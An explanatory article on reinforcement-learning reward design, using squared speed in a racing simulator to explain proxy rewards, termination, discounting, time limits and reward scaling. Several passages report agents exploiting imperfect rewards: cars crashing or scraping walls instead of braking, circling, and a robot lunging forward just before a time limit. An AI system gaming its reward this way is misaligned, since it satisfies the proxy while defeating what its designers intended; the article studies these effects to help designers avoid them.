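# Uninformative and badly scaled rewards in reinforcement learning: the case of squared speed

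## Rewards, proxies and two ways a reward can fall short

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a reward, a number it receives after every step. A designer has to choose this reward. For example, a designer might want an agent to drive a car around the track in a racing simulator quickly and without crashing. An easy choice is to set the reward at each step to the square of the car's speed, regardless of direction. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, tried this reward in Torcs, an open-source racing game. They named two difficulties: the agent has to find out for itself that leaving the road or hitting an obstacle lowers its future speed, and squared speed has a large numerical range.

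A designer could fix one of these faults and still have the other. Squared speed is a proxy reward, meaning that it stands in for what the designer wants and may not match it. It is also uninformative about staying on the road, because a car heading for a wall at full speed earns exactly as much, until it crashes, as a car driving down the straight at the same speed.

### How an agent learns from a reward

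At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The Torcs car receives a greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels and acts five times a second. Each of its nine actions pairs a steering command (left, right or neither) with a pedal command (accelerate, brake or neither). Strictly speaking, one image is not a complete state, because it does not show how fast the car is going. Sutton and Barto, in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, require a state to include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future.

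A policy is the agent's rule for driving: for each state, it gives the probability of each action. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of future rewards, with later ones weighted less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* recommends converting γ into seconds to understand its effect. At five steps a second and γ = 0.99, a reward loses nine tenths of its weight after about 229 steps, or 46 seconds. With γ = 0.9, the same loss takes about 22 steps, or less than five seconds, so a crash further ahead than that has little weight.

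The Q-value of an action, Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and drives as well as possible afterwards. An agent with correct Q-values needs nothing else, since it can simply take the action with the highest one. It could estimate them by driving every episode to its end and averaging the returns, but Q-learning, one of the standard methods, does not wait that long. The return from now on equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next state, so the agent can use its own current estimate for the next state in place of the rewards it has not yet seen. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, it computes a target:

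target = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

It then moves its old estimate of Q(s, a) part of the way towards the target. Updating one estimate using another is called bootstrapping. Say γ is 0.9, the car accelerates and earns 4, and the agent's best estimate for the next state is 90. The target is 4 + 0.9 × 90 = 85. If the old estimate was 80 and the agent moves a tenth of the way, the new estimate is 80.5. Only 4 of the target's 85 points came from the simulator. The other 81 come from the agent's own earlier guess, so if that guess is wrong (perhaps because a bend lies ahead that the car cannot take at this speed), the target is wrong too.

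Termination is the end of an episode, after which the agent can earn no more reward. Sutton and Barto treat it as entry into a special state that the agent never leaves and where every reward is zero. The value of that state is therefore zero, and the target for the last step is r alone. If the car in the example hits a wall and the simulator ends the episode, the target is 4 instead of 85. In some simulators, a crash only slows the car or leaves it stuck, and the agent loses reward by receiving a series of low rewards.

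### Three properties of a reward

People who call a reward bad may have any of three complaints in mind.

A reward can fall short when the best policy under it is not the policy the designer wants. Return ranks policies, so one can test a reward by comparing its ranking with the designer's. In an example from Knox, a car earns +1 for each of four steps of progress and −1 for then crashing, for a total of +3, while a car that stays parked earns 0. Few people would agree with this reward's ranking of the crash above the parked car.

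Or they may mean that the reward gives an untrained agent nothing to learn from. At the start of training, an agent drives more or less at random. If random driving never earns any reward, the reward is of little use, even if its optimum is exactly the desired behavior.

The other way a reward can fall short is in its scale. Two rewards can describe the same task, yet an algorithm can learn better from one than the other, because a neural network trains differently when its targets are in the thousands than when they are near 1.

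It is easy to mistake one property of a reward for another, especially to take fast learning as a sign of a good optimum. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) warn about this when discussing reward shaping, which adds extra rewards as hints. These hints can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach, and the designer sees only the speed-up.

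Hints don't have to do this damage. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed that a designer can give every state a score Φ, such as the distance covered so far round the track, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward without changing the best policy. Over a whole drive, the additions cancel except for the starting state's score and the final state's discounted score. The starting score is the same for every policy. The final score must be too, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual way to ensure this, which is to set Φ to zero in every terminal state. Otherwise, a car could gain or lose reward depending on where it crashed.

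Here is how four candidate rewards for the racing car compare.

| Reward at each step | Best policy | Guidance early in training | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared speed | Fast, in any direction; uneven speed can beat steady speed | Immediate for going faster; none for staying on the road until a crash has cost something | Ten times the speed earns a hundred times the reward |
| Speed | Longest path driven, in any direction | The same as for squared speed | Ten times the speed earns ten times the reward |
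| Progress along the track | Furthest round the track in a fixed time | Immediate for speed and heading; the cost of a crash still comes late | Like speed, but negative when the car goes backwards |
| 1 for finishing, otherwise 0 | Surest finish if γ = 1; a trade between sure and early if γ < 1 | None until the first finish | Never above 1, and nearly all zeros |

Squaring speed can change which car earns more, as well as the size of the rewards. With one reward per second, a car that holds 30 metres per second for two seconds covers 60 metres and earns 900 + 900 = 1,800. A car that drives at 10 metres per second and then at 45 covers only 55 metres but earns 100 + 2,025 = 2,125, so the car with the lower average speed gets the higher total reward. Plain speed avoids this problem because the speeds add up to the distance driven. Under both rewards, however, a car can earn as much by circling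 in a car park as by racing.

How much this matters depends on the track. On a narrow walled oval, a car can only go fast by driving around the track, so the best policy for squared speed may look much like decent racing, though possibly in the wrong direction. Whether a reward's optimum is good or bad therefore depends on the environment as well as the reward.

Rewarding progress along the track accounts for direction, since driving the wrong way subtracts from the total. But if the episode ends at a finish line and γ is 1, the rewards for every completed lap add up to one lap of progress, however long the car took, so any preference for finishing faster has to come from discounting or a time limit.

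The same thing happens with a reward of 1 for finishing. Without discounting, the expected return is the probability of finishing, so a slow car that never crashes has a higher expected return than a fast one that crashes once in twenty attempts. Sutton and Barto set a version of this as an exercise. A robot earns +1 for escaping a maze and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, and shows no improvement. It may never have escaped, and so have received only zeros, or it may escape every time and gain nothing by escaping faster. Discounting with γ = 0.99 does give faster laps a higher return, but the difference is small in absolute terms. At five steps a second, a 60-second lap has a return of about 0.050 from the start, and a 50-second lap about 0.082.

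### Multiplying rewards, and adding to them

Designers often rescale a reward to make its numbers more convenient, and multiplying every reward by the same positive constant c is safe as far as the best policy goes. The proof is short. Each term of the return contains exactly one reward, so the return of every drive becomes c times what it was:

cR₁ + γcR₂ + γ²cR₃ + … = c(R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …) = cG

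Multiplying every reward by a positive constant c multiplies every policy's expected return by c, so the policies keep the same ranking. This holds even when episodes terminate, because the zero reward after termination stays zero. Multiplying does change the reward scale, so it can change how well an algorithm learns. It doesn't change the ratio between the largest and smallest rewards. Dividing squared speed by a thousand makes the rewards smaller, but a fast car still gets a hundred times the reward of a slow one.

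Adding a constant k to every reward is another matter. Over an episode of N steps it adds

k(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᴺ⁻¹) = k(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ)

to the return. If all episodes have the same length, or none ever ends, this is the same amount for every policy and the ranking stands. If the agent's actions affect N, the amount differs from one policy to another. Take γ = 1 and two drivers. A steady one earns 1 per step for 100 steps, 100 in all. A reckless one earns 5 per step for ten steps and crashes, which ends the episode at 50. Now subtract 2 from every reward. The steady driver gets −1 a hundred times, or −100, and the reckless driver gets 3 ten times, or +30. The best of the two has changed, although the gap between a good step and a bad step is what it always was. The cause is the zero after termination, which the subtraction does not reach.

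In the extreme case, the reward is the same at every step, and only its sign affects what the agent should do. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, includes one where the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out or enter a third that ends the episode. If every reward is +1, the agent should stay in the first two states, and if every reward is −1, it should leave at once. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar case in a grid world, where −1 per step sends the agent to the goal by the shortest route and +1 per step makes it avoid the goal.

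Adding a constant to every reward can change the optimal policy when episodes can end at different times, but some published claims omit this exception. *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023) contains a proof that neither scaling nor shifting rewards changes the optimal policy. The proof for shifting assumes that every Q-value changes by the same constant, which is false when episode lengths can differ. The Farama Foundation's *Rewards*, a documentation page for a driving simulator, also states that shifting leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but the same passage includes a counterexample. The simulator forbids negative rewards because an agent might cause a collision to end an episode early.

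Squared speed is never negative, so a crash that ends the episode can only lose the car future reward, even without a crash penalty. A designer who subtracts the average reward to make the numbers more manageable could unknowingly remove this deterrent, because below-average rewards become negative. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) points out that when rewards are always positive, the zero value after termination discourages every ending, including success. If crossing the finish line ends the episode, a car rewarded for squared speed may do better by driving on without crossing it.

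A shift that leaves the best policy unchanged can still affect how soon the agent finds it. In a toy goal-reaching task in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022), shifting the reward helped the agent find a near-optimal policy sooner, and that policy was also optimal before the shift. This probably happens because of where the agent's value estimates start. If they start near zero and all true values are well above zero, actions the agent has tried look better than untried ones, so it tends to repeat them. Shifting the rewards below zero makes the untried actions look better.

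There are four main views on what to do about a reward like squared speed. Knox and colleagues, writing on autonomous driving, want the reward to express the designer's intent and include every outcome that matters. The Farama Foundation prefers a reward as simple as possible and expects sensible driving to emerge from learning. A third approach keeps the reward and changes the learner so that the size and spread of the rewards no longer disrupt learning. Gao and colleagues take the missing information from demonstrations, which are recorded steps of another driver, either a human or a trained agent. The agent learns from these before it starts driving.

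## How a crash lowers future reward, and why an agent is slow to learn it

A reward of squared speed includes no penalty for crashing. When a car hits a wall, it loses only the future reward it would have received by driving on. The agent cannot take that loss into account until it has learned roughly how much reward to expect from the road ahead.

One corner is enough to show this. A car approaches at 20 metres per second. It can brake to 10 for a single step, get round, and then drive at 20 for ever. Or it can hold 20 and hit the wall, which ends the episode. With γ = 0.9 and squared speed, each step at 20 earns 400, so the open road beyond the corner has a value of 400/(1 − 0.9) = 4,000. The two actions compare as follows:

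Q(brake) = 100 + 0.9 × 4,000 = 3,700

Q(hold) = 400 + 0.9 × 0 = 400

Braking is worth more than nine times as much as not braking, but an agent can calculate this only if it has learned that the open road is worth 4,000. Let V be the agent's current estimate of the open road's value. The agent prefers to brake when 100 + 0.9V > 400, so V has to be above 333. With plain speed as the reward, the condition is 10 + 0.9V > 20, so V has to be above 11.1, and its true value is 200.

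An agent whose estimates start at zero is below both thresholds. Suppose it tries each action once and replaces its estimates with the new targets. It now has Q(brake) = 100 and Q(hold) = 400, so it prefers to hold, which leads into the wall. It calculated both targets correctly, but it has never driven on the road beyond the corner, so its estimate for braking leaves out the reward available there.

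The agent can learn V only by getting past the corner, which it now does only when it brakes by chance. If it replaces old estimates outright, one step on the open road raises V to 400, just enough to pass the threshold of 333. If it moves each estimate a tenth of the way toward the new one, V after n steps is 4,000 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ), which passes 333 on the ninth step. With plain speed as the reward, V passes its threshold on the sixth step. In both cases, Q(brake) keeps its old value until the agent brakes at this corner again.

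An agent can take a long time to try braking by chance. After Gao and colleagues trained a Q-learning agent on demonstrations, they let it drive with a 1% chance of choosing a random action at each step. Three of its nine actions were braking, so an agent that preferred to hold its speed would brake at any given step in about one of every 300 approaches. They kept the rate low to protect what the agent had already learned. An agent starting from nothing would normally explore more.

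### How the loss moves back along the road

Most agents will have driven on a straight before they reach the corner, so their value estimates will no longer be zero. They will have learned that speed earns reward, and they may value every stretch of road at about 4,000, including the stretch in front of the wall. They then have to lower these estimates, and bootstrapping lowers them one state at a time.

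Suppose the car's last chance to brake in time is four steps before the wall, and every action after that ends in a crash. The agent holds its speed and, as it passes each state, replaces its old estimate for that state with the target.

| Crashes so far | 4 steps before the wall | 3 steps | 2 steps | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 400 |
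| 2 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 760 | 400 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 1,084 | 760 | 400 |
| 4 | 1,376 | 1,084 | 760 | 400 |

The first crash corrects only the estimate for the last step, where the target is 400 because no reward follows. One step earlier, the target was still 400 + 0.9 × 4,000 = 4,000, because the agent computed it before hitting the wall. The second crash lowers that target to 400 + 0.9 × 400 = 760, and each later crash corrects the estimate one step further back. At the point where braking would still help, braking is worth 3,700, but the agent values holding its speed at 4,000 until the fourth crash. It therefore crashes four times before it prefers braking. If each update moves the estimate only a tenth of the way to its target, the agent needs 19 crashes.

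The number of steps grows with the distance at which a car has to start braking. In *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Fuchs, Song and colleagues trained an agent to race in a realistic PlayStation game, and it learned to slow down about 100 metres before one hairpin bend. At 50 metres per second and ten decisions a second, the car would cover that distance in 20 steps.

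Multi-step targets and stored experience can shorten this process. Fuchs and colleagues replaced the usual one-step target with a five-step one, which adds up five rewards the car actually received before relying on an estimate. They gave stability as their reason, but a five-step target also lets one crash correct the estimates for the last five states together. Like Gao and colleagues, they also store past steps and learn from them repeatedly, so the agent can use one crash in many updates and needs fewer new ones.

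### When crashing is the best policy

So far the agent has been wrong to crash. With a low enough discount factor it would be right, in the sense that no other policy earns a higher return. Let F be the reward for a fast step and b the reward for the braking step. Braking is better when

b + γF/(1 − γ) > F, or γ/(1 − γ) > 1 − b/F

With squared speed, b/F is 100/400, and braking gives the higher return only if γ is above 3/7, about 0.43. With plain speed, b/F is 10/20 and the threshold is 1/3. Squaring lowers the reward for a braking step relative to a fast step, so the agent needs a higher γ before it will brake.

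Hardly anyone would train a driver with γ = 0.43, but that example requires only one slow step. Suppose the car must instead cover the last 28 metres at 10 metres per second, which takes 14 steps at five steps a second. If it stays at 20 metres per second, it covers that distance in seven steps and then crashes. With γ = 0.9, the returns under squared speed are 1,686 for braking and 2,087 for crashing. Under plain speed they are 123 for braking and 104 for crashing. The car therefore maximises its return by crashing under squared speed and by braking under plain speed. Braking now has the higher return only if γ is above about 0.915 for squared speed or 0.882 for plain speed, and both are values someone might plausibly choose.

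Fuchs and colleagues saw something similar in Gran Turismo, where they rewarded progress along the track. They explained that discounting biases the agent towards short-term reward, which weakens its incentive to brake. Until they added a penalty for touching the wall, the trained cars scraped along the walls in sharp curves instead of braking.

I would not put all of this down to a short horizon, though, and the report's own corner gives a reason for doubt.

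Fuchs and colleagues used discount factors of 0.98 and 0.982 at ten decisions a second, so a reward's weight falls to a tenth after 11 to 13 seconds. With a horizon that long, a car in the 28-metre example would brake under either reward. But hitting the wall ends the episode in that example, whereas in Gran Turismo a car can keep driving after it touches a wall.

### What happens after the crash

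Gao and colleagues say that a crash lowers future speed, which fits a car that is stuck or slowed at least as well as an episode that ends. The return after a crash depends heavily on which of these happens. The table gives the return for holding 20 and hitting the wall at the first corner, again with γ = 0.9. Braking there, with one slow step, gives a return of 3,700 under squared speed and 190 under plain speed.

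| After hitting the wall | Squared speed | Plain speed |
|---|---|---|
| The episode ends | 400 | 20 |
| The car is stuck for 20 steps, then drives on at 20 | 838 | 42 |
| The car is stuck for 5 steps, then drives on at 20 | 2,526 | 126 |
| The car slows to 10 for one step, then drives on at 20 | 3,730 | 191 |
| The car is back on the road at once, at 20 | 4,000 | 200 |

In the last two rows, hitting the wall gives a higher return than braking. If the game puts the car straight back on the road at full speed, the agent loses no reward by crashing, while braking means one slow step, so it should crash whatever the discount factor. If the car restarted from a standstill, the agent would still lose some reward while the car regained its speed.

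The row above it is closer to scraping along a wall. Here the wall takes away exactly as much speed as braking would, but one step later, and discounting makes a later loss smaller. Under squared speed the advantage of scraping is 300 × (1 − γ), which is 30 at γ = 0.9, 6 at γ = 0.98, and zero only at γ = 1. If the wall takes away less speed than braking, scraping can be better even without discounting. Both effects could have contributed in Gran Turismo, but we can't tell from the behaviour alone how much each did.

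Ending the episode also changes what the agent learns from. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trains simulated characters to copy recorded movements, ends the episode when a character falls and gives it zero reward for the remaining time. *DeepMimic* notes that without this early stop, the data from early training would consist mostly of characters struggling on the ground. Similarly, a car wedged against a barrier would fill its training data with time spent stuck.

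A designer can also choose how much future reward a crash takes away. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) did this for a simulated four-legged robot with an arm in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*. Whenever the robot exceeds a safety limit, the method multiplies the current reward and every later one by 1 − δ, where δ is the probability that the episode ends at that step. For soft limits, δ grows with the size of the violation up to a cap. For hard limits, δ is 1, so the robot receives no further reward.

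For a car that bounces off the wall and drives on at 20, this makes hitting the wall worth (1 − δ) × 4,000, so braking is better once δ is above 7.5%. If δ is capped below that, the best policy is still to hit the wall. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues accordingly describe soft limits as strong preferences, not guarantees. In their tests, the constraints cut the time beyond soft limits by up to a factor of ten compared with an unconstrained robot, and the constrained robot never broke a hard limit. This suggests that lost future reward can be a strong deterrent when its size is set deliberately.

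A crash can lower future reward without stopping the simulator. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the simulation running after a violation and multiplies γ by a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks exponentially as the violation grows. Later rewards then count for less in the agent's target, even if the car keeps moving.

### What squaring does to the preferred driving

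When no wall is near, squaring the speed rewards the car for varying it. If the car receives one reward per second, driving at 20 metres per second for one second and 10 for the next earns 500, while driving at 15 for both seconds covers the same 30 metres and earns 450. In general, the average reward per second is the square of the average speed plus the variance of the speed. This is 225 + 25 = 250 for the varying speed and 225 + 0 = 225 for the steady speed.

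However, squared speed has the advantage of rewarding driving faster on a course with a finish line, even without discounting. A car that crosses a fixed distance D at constant speed v takes D/v seconds. With plain speed as the reward, the undiscounted total is v × D/v = D at any speed, because a slower car collects smaller rewards for longer. Squaring the speed makes the total v² × D/v = vD, which rises with speed. Over 1,000 metres, plain speed gives a total reward of 1,000 at any speed, while squared speed gives 10,000 at 10 metres per second and 20,000 at 20.

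This holds only for constant speeds. If a car drives half of the 1,000 metres at 10 metres per second and the other half at 30, it earns 5,000 + 15,000 = 20,000 and takes 66.7 seconds. A car that holds 19 metres per second takes only 52.6 seconds but earns less, 19,000. The return depends on the car's speed averaged over distance, whereas the lap time depends most on the slow stretches, because the car spends most of its time there. How far an agent can exploit this depends on how hard the car can accelerate and how many corners force it to slow down anyway.

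The car also doesn't have to take the corner, because neither the squared-speed reward nor the plain-speed reward depends on direction. If there is room to circle in front of the corner, circling forever at speed u is worth 10u² at γ = 0.9, which is more than the 3,700 for braking when u is above 19.2 metres per second. Under plain speed, the threshold is 19 metres per second.

### Why the sign of a reward affects the length of an episode

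Because termination is worth zero, an agent does better by staying alive if rewards are always positive, and by ending the episode early if they are always negative. The switch can happen while some rewards are still positive, as in the corner example. Suppose we subtract k from every squared-speed reward. Holding speed and crashing is then worth 400 − k, and braking is worth 3,700 − 10k, because the car that survives loses k again at every later step. Crashing becomes the better choice once k is above about 367, when a step on the open road still earns a reward of 33.

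*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two tendencies survival bias and termination bias. In adversarial imitation learning, the agent's reward comes from a classifier trained to distinguish its behaviour from an expert's, and the formula that converts the classifier's output into a reward can make every reward positive or every reward negative. Either can interfere with the task, so the paper recommends formulas that allow both signs. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) illustrates the idea with a perfect classifier that gives a reward of R for an expert's action and −R for any other, which discourages both endless loops and wrong shortcuts. It also warns that in tasks with several possible endings, too much penalty can teach the agent to reach the quickest ending without finishing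 the task. Driving on a racetrack with walls and a finish line is a task of this kind.

In *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019) showed this effect with a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, which sets the motor's torque in proportion to the pendulum's angle, so they could plot the average cost for every policy. The best θ is about −0.1. When each step added a cost and the episode ended once the pendulum tipped by more than 2 radians, a second, false optimum appeared at θ = 0.5, where the motor pushes the pendulum over the limit and the costs stop. A penalty for termination or a bonus for every step survived can remove the false optimum. Converting the costs into rewards between 0 and 1 can also remove it, without a bonus to tune, but this conversion slowed learning in one of their other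 tests.

Simulated walking robots offer the most evidence on survival bonuses, because a fall usually ends the episode, as a crash does for the car. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained a two-legged walker ten times with each of three bonuses, 0, 1 and 5 per step, and left the bonus out during testing. A bonus of 1 clearly worked best. With no bonus, the walker tended to fall forwards, and with a bonus of 5 it balanced without ever taking a step.

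Other researchers succeeded without a bonus. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) subtracts it during training on several walking tasks, arguing that it discourages the agent from trying policies that fall early, even though some of them lead to walking. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) also trains without the bonus. Its agents learned to move when a fall ended the episode, and failed when it did not. One of them used the same learning algorithm as Reda and colleagues, so the algorithm alone cannot explain the different results. The simulators and rewards also differed. Reda's reward included penalties for effort, unnecessary collisions and joints near their limits, and without a bonus those penalties may have meant that the walker lost too little future reward by falling.

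A squared-speed reward doesn't encourage the agent to stand still, because a parked car earns nothing. But it also does little to encourage careful driving. A car moving at 1 metre per second earns 1 per step, so an agent early in training that stays on the road by driving slowly earns almost nothing.

Designers still handle the sign of the reward in different ways. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for learning locomotion from human movement, adds a constant survival reward at every step to discourage early endings and keep the total positive. *Load-Aware Quadruped Navigation with Online Contact-based Geometry Estimation* (2026) subtracts a constant at every step so that a four-legged robot will hurry to its goal, and gives a separate reward for each ending: 400 for success, −40 for running out of time, −50 for getting stuck and −10 for a collision. Before discounting, a robot that cannot reach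 the goal would lose less by colliding with something than by running out of time.

The reward on the final step also varies between environments. *SafeExplorer* (2026) lists the rewards its simulated robots receive at termination. One gets 0, another still gets its bonus of 1 for being healthy, minus some deductions, and a third gets a penalty of 1. The Farama Foundation bans negative rewards except in parking, where the reward is minus the distance to the target, with a further deduction for a collision. If a collision ends the parking episode, the deduction has to be larger than the total negative reward the agent avoids by stopping early in order to discourage crashing.

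Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues found another reason to avoid negative rewards. Their factor of 1 − δ shrinks any reward or penalty the robot receives during a violation. A penalty for using too much power would therefore be weakest when the robot exceeds its power limit, and would be zero if the limit were hard. They replaced every such penalty with a reward that is never negative and falls as the behaviour gets worse.

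### Time limits

Most training episodes also end after a fixed number of steps, however well the agent is doing. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes limits that are part of the task, where nothing after the limit matters, from limits that are only a convenience for training, where the agent should learn to carry on beyond them.

When the time limit is part of the task, an agent has less future reward to lose as time runs out. Pardo and colleagues tested this with a car stuck behind a slow queue, nine places from an exit. Staying in the queue moves the car forward half the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but carries a 10% risk of a collision, which ends the episode. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit, so a collision hurts the car's return only by ending its chance of getting there. With unlimited time and no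 discounting, the car should never overtake. With a deadline, the right choice depends on the time left and the distance to go. An agent that could see the remaining time learned to adapt to both, while agents that could not see it settled on various worse strategies.

The same thing happened with a simulated one-legged robot. When its input included the time, it hopped along normally and then threw itself forwards just before the limit. This gained it a little distance, and the resulting fall would come too late to reduce its reward. A racing car whose input showed that the episode was about to end would have the same reason not to brake for the last corner.

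When the time limit is only a convenience, treating it as a real termination misinforms the agent. Suppose the car is driving safely at 20 on the open road when the time runs out. If the learning program records this as a termination, the target for the last step is 400, the same as for hitting the wall. With γ = 0.99, the open road should be worth 40,000. If one step in a hundred ends this way and the agent cannot see the clock, it will learn a value of about 20,100, and so will underestimate by about half the future reward it would lose in a crash.

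The fix is to keep bootstrapping at a time limit, using r + γ times the estimate for the next state, and to use r alone only for real terminations. With this change, Pardo and colleagues trained the one-legged robot on episodes of 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps. Reda and colleagues also saw large improvements, especially for two simulated robots that reach the time limit more often. Treating a time limit as a termination does more harm as an agent improves, because the time limit ends nearly every episode for a car that rarely crashes.

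## How a large numerical range disturbs learning

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best, but it can determine whether an agent finds that policy. The proof that the best policy stays the same compares only the returns of policies and does not cover how a learning algorithm searches for the best one.

The scale of the rewards does not affect some programs. If an agent keeps its Q-values in a table and they all start at zero, multiplying the rewards by a positive constant c multiplies every target and every estimate by c. This doesn't change which action has the highest estimate at any point in training, so the agent drives exactly as before.

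A neural network doesn't scale like this. Its initial outputs are small random numbers regardless of the reward, and programmers choose its learning rate and other settings for targets of a certain size. For a car with a top speed of 30 metres per second and γ = 0.99, values reach 30/(1 − 0.99) = 3,000 with speed as the reward and 900/(1 − 0.99) = 90,000 with squared speed.

### Errors, gradients and steps

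A program trains a network by following the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. With the squared-error loss ½(target − Q)², the gradient is

−(target − Q) × ∇Q

where ∇Q is the rate at which the estimate itself changes with each weight. If the target grows thirtyfold while the network still outputs roughly zero, the error and the gradient grow about thirtyfold too.

Steps thirty times as large do no harm if Q is a single weight, because the weight also has to move thirty times as far. But a network with several layers multiplies weights together, and the larger steps can then make training unstable. For example, suppose Q = u × v, with u and v both starting at 1 and a learning rate of 0.01. If the target is 30, the plain-speed reward for one step at top speed, the estimate reaches 29.8 after twelve updates and settles at 30. If the target is 900, the estimate goes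 to 100, then 8,087, then about 40 million, and keeps growing. Dividing either the learning rate or the reward by thirty would fix this.

Many algorithms train two networks, an actor that picks the actions and a critic that estimates their values. *Reward Inflation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the critic's gradient grows with the square of the reward scale, while the actor's grows only in proportion to the scale. The critic's gradient grows faster because it multiplies the error by ∇Q, and both grow in proportion to the scale. By that estimate, multiplying the reward by 30 makes the critic's gradient 900 times as large. The exact power depends on the network. In the two-weight example, ∇Q grows only with the square root of the target, so the gradient grows as the target to the power 1.5.

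Most programs use an optimiser such as Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. Each weight then moves by roughly the learning rate per update, however large the error. This prevents the explosion above, but a large target takes more updates to reach. Suppose the network's output is a weighted sum of 512 features, each of size 1, and the learning rate is 0.001. One update can change the output by about 0.5, so reaching 3,000 takes about 5,900 updates and reaching 90,000 takes about 176,000. In practice the features grow as well, which reduces both numbers of updates.

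Steps of a fixed size are too large when rewards are tiny. If two actions differ in value by 0.01 and a single update can move the output by 0.5, random variation in the updates can easily hide the difference.

### Constants chosen for smaller numbers

Many programs also clip the gradient, shortening it whenever it exceeds a fixed length. With a limit of 10 and typical gradients of 2, clipping affects only rare, very large errors. If a designer multiplies the rewards by thirty, nearly every gradient exceeds the limit, and a very large error changes the weights no more than a typical one.

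Multiplying the rewards by a fixed constant can even change which action the agent prefers after unlimited training. The Huber loss, common in Q-learning with neural networks, acts like a squared-error loss for errors below 1 and like an absolute-error loss for larger ones. A squared-error loss is smallest at the average of the targets, and an absolute-error loss is smallest at their median.

In the earlier corner example with squared speed and γ = 0.9, braking is worth 3,700. Suppose that holding speed now gets the car round the corner six times in ten, for a target of 4,000, and otherwise puts it into the wall, for a target of 400. Holding speed is then worth 2,560 on average, so the car should brake. But nearly all the errors are far above 1, and the Huber loss is smallest when the estimate for holding speed is about 3,999, so the agent holds its speed. If the designer divides every reward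 by 4,000, all the errors fall below 1. The agent then learns values of 0.64 for holding speed and 0.925 for braking, so it brakes.

Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) point out in *Return-based Scaling* that rescaling the errors, the losses or the gradients often has the same effect in a simple agent, but the choice matters once the agent uses Huber losses, clipping or an adaptive optimiser. They also found that losses could differ by ten orders of magnitude between Atari games, so no single clipping threshold could suit all of them. The right size for the fixed margin in DQfD, a method for learning from demonstrations, also depends on the reward scale.

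### Temperature

Some methods encourage exploration by rewarding an agent for varying its choices. Soft actor-critic (SAC) adds α times the policy's entropy to the reward, where entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices and the temperature α weights this bonus. In such entropy-regularised methods, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(Q/α), so multiplying the rewards by c acts like dividing α by c.

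If the Q-values of two actions differ by 10 and α = 10, the agent is e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely to pick the better action as the worse one, so it picks the worse one 27% of the time. If the rewards are thirty times larger, the gap is 300 and the ratio is e³⁰, so the agent picks the worse action about once in ten trillion choices and has practically stopped exploring. The designer would have to raise α to 300 to restore the original 27%.

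Scaling rewards down too far has the opposite effect. Dividing the larger rewards by 900 shrinks the gap from 300 to 1/3, and at α = 10 the agent picks the worse action 49% of the time. The proof that a multiplier is harmless assumes that the agent maximises return alone, so it doesn't apply here. With an entropy bonus in the objective, a multiplier changes the best policy. Many versions of SAC adjust α during training to hold the entropy near a set level, which can compensate for a multiplier once α has adjusted.

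### Why dividing by 900 is not enough

Dividing squared speed by 900 puts every reward between 0 and 1 but keeps the ratios between them. Going from 5 to 6 metres per second still adds 11/900 to the reward, while going from 29 to 30 adds 59/900. If the reward were proportional to speed instead, both increases would add the same amount.

A large range of values disturbs learning because the network uses the same weights for all states. A 1% error in a value of 90,000 is 900, more than eighty times the difference of 11 between the rewards for 5 and 6 metres per second. In a squared-error loss, an error of 900 counts for 810,000 and an error of 11 for 121, so training mostly reduces errors on the fast stretches and can leave small differences at low speed unlearned. Dividing all rewards by 900 does not change these proportions. Once the agent has learned what the road ahead is worth, however,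 the difference in value between crashing and getting round a corner is much larger than 11, so the range of the rewards is more likely to spoil fine choices between slow speeds than to hide how bad a crash is.

van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, have experimental evidence that uneven differences do harm. They studied action gaps, where a state's action gap is the difference in Q-value between its best and second-best actions. Their agent moved along a chain of 50 states and should always have gone left. It estimated Q-values with a linear function whose features covered up to five neighbouring states. With low discount factors it failed, and the usual explanation was that the gaps were too small.

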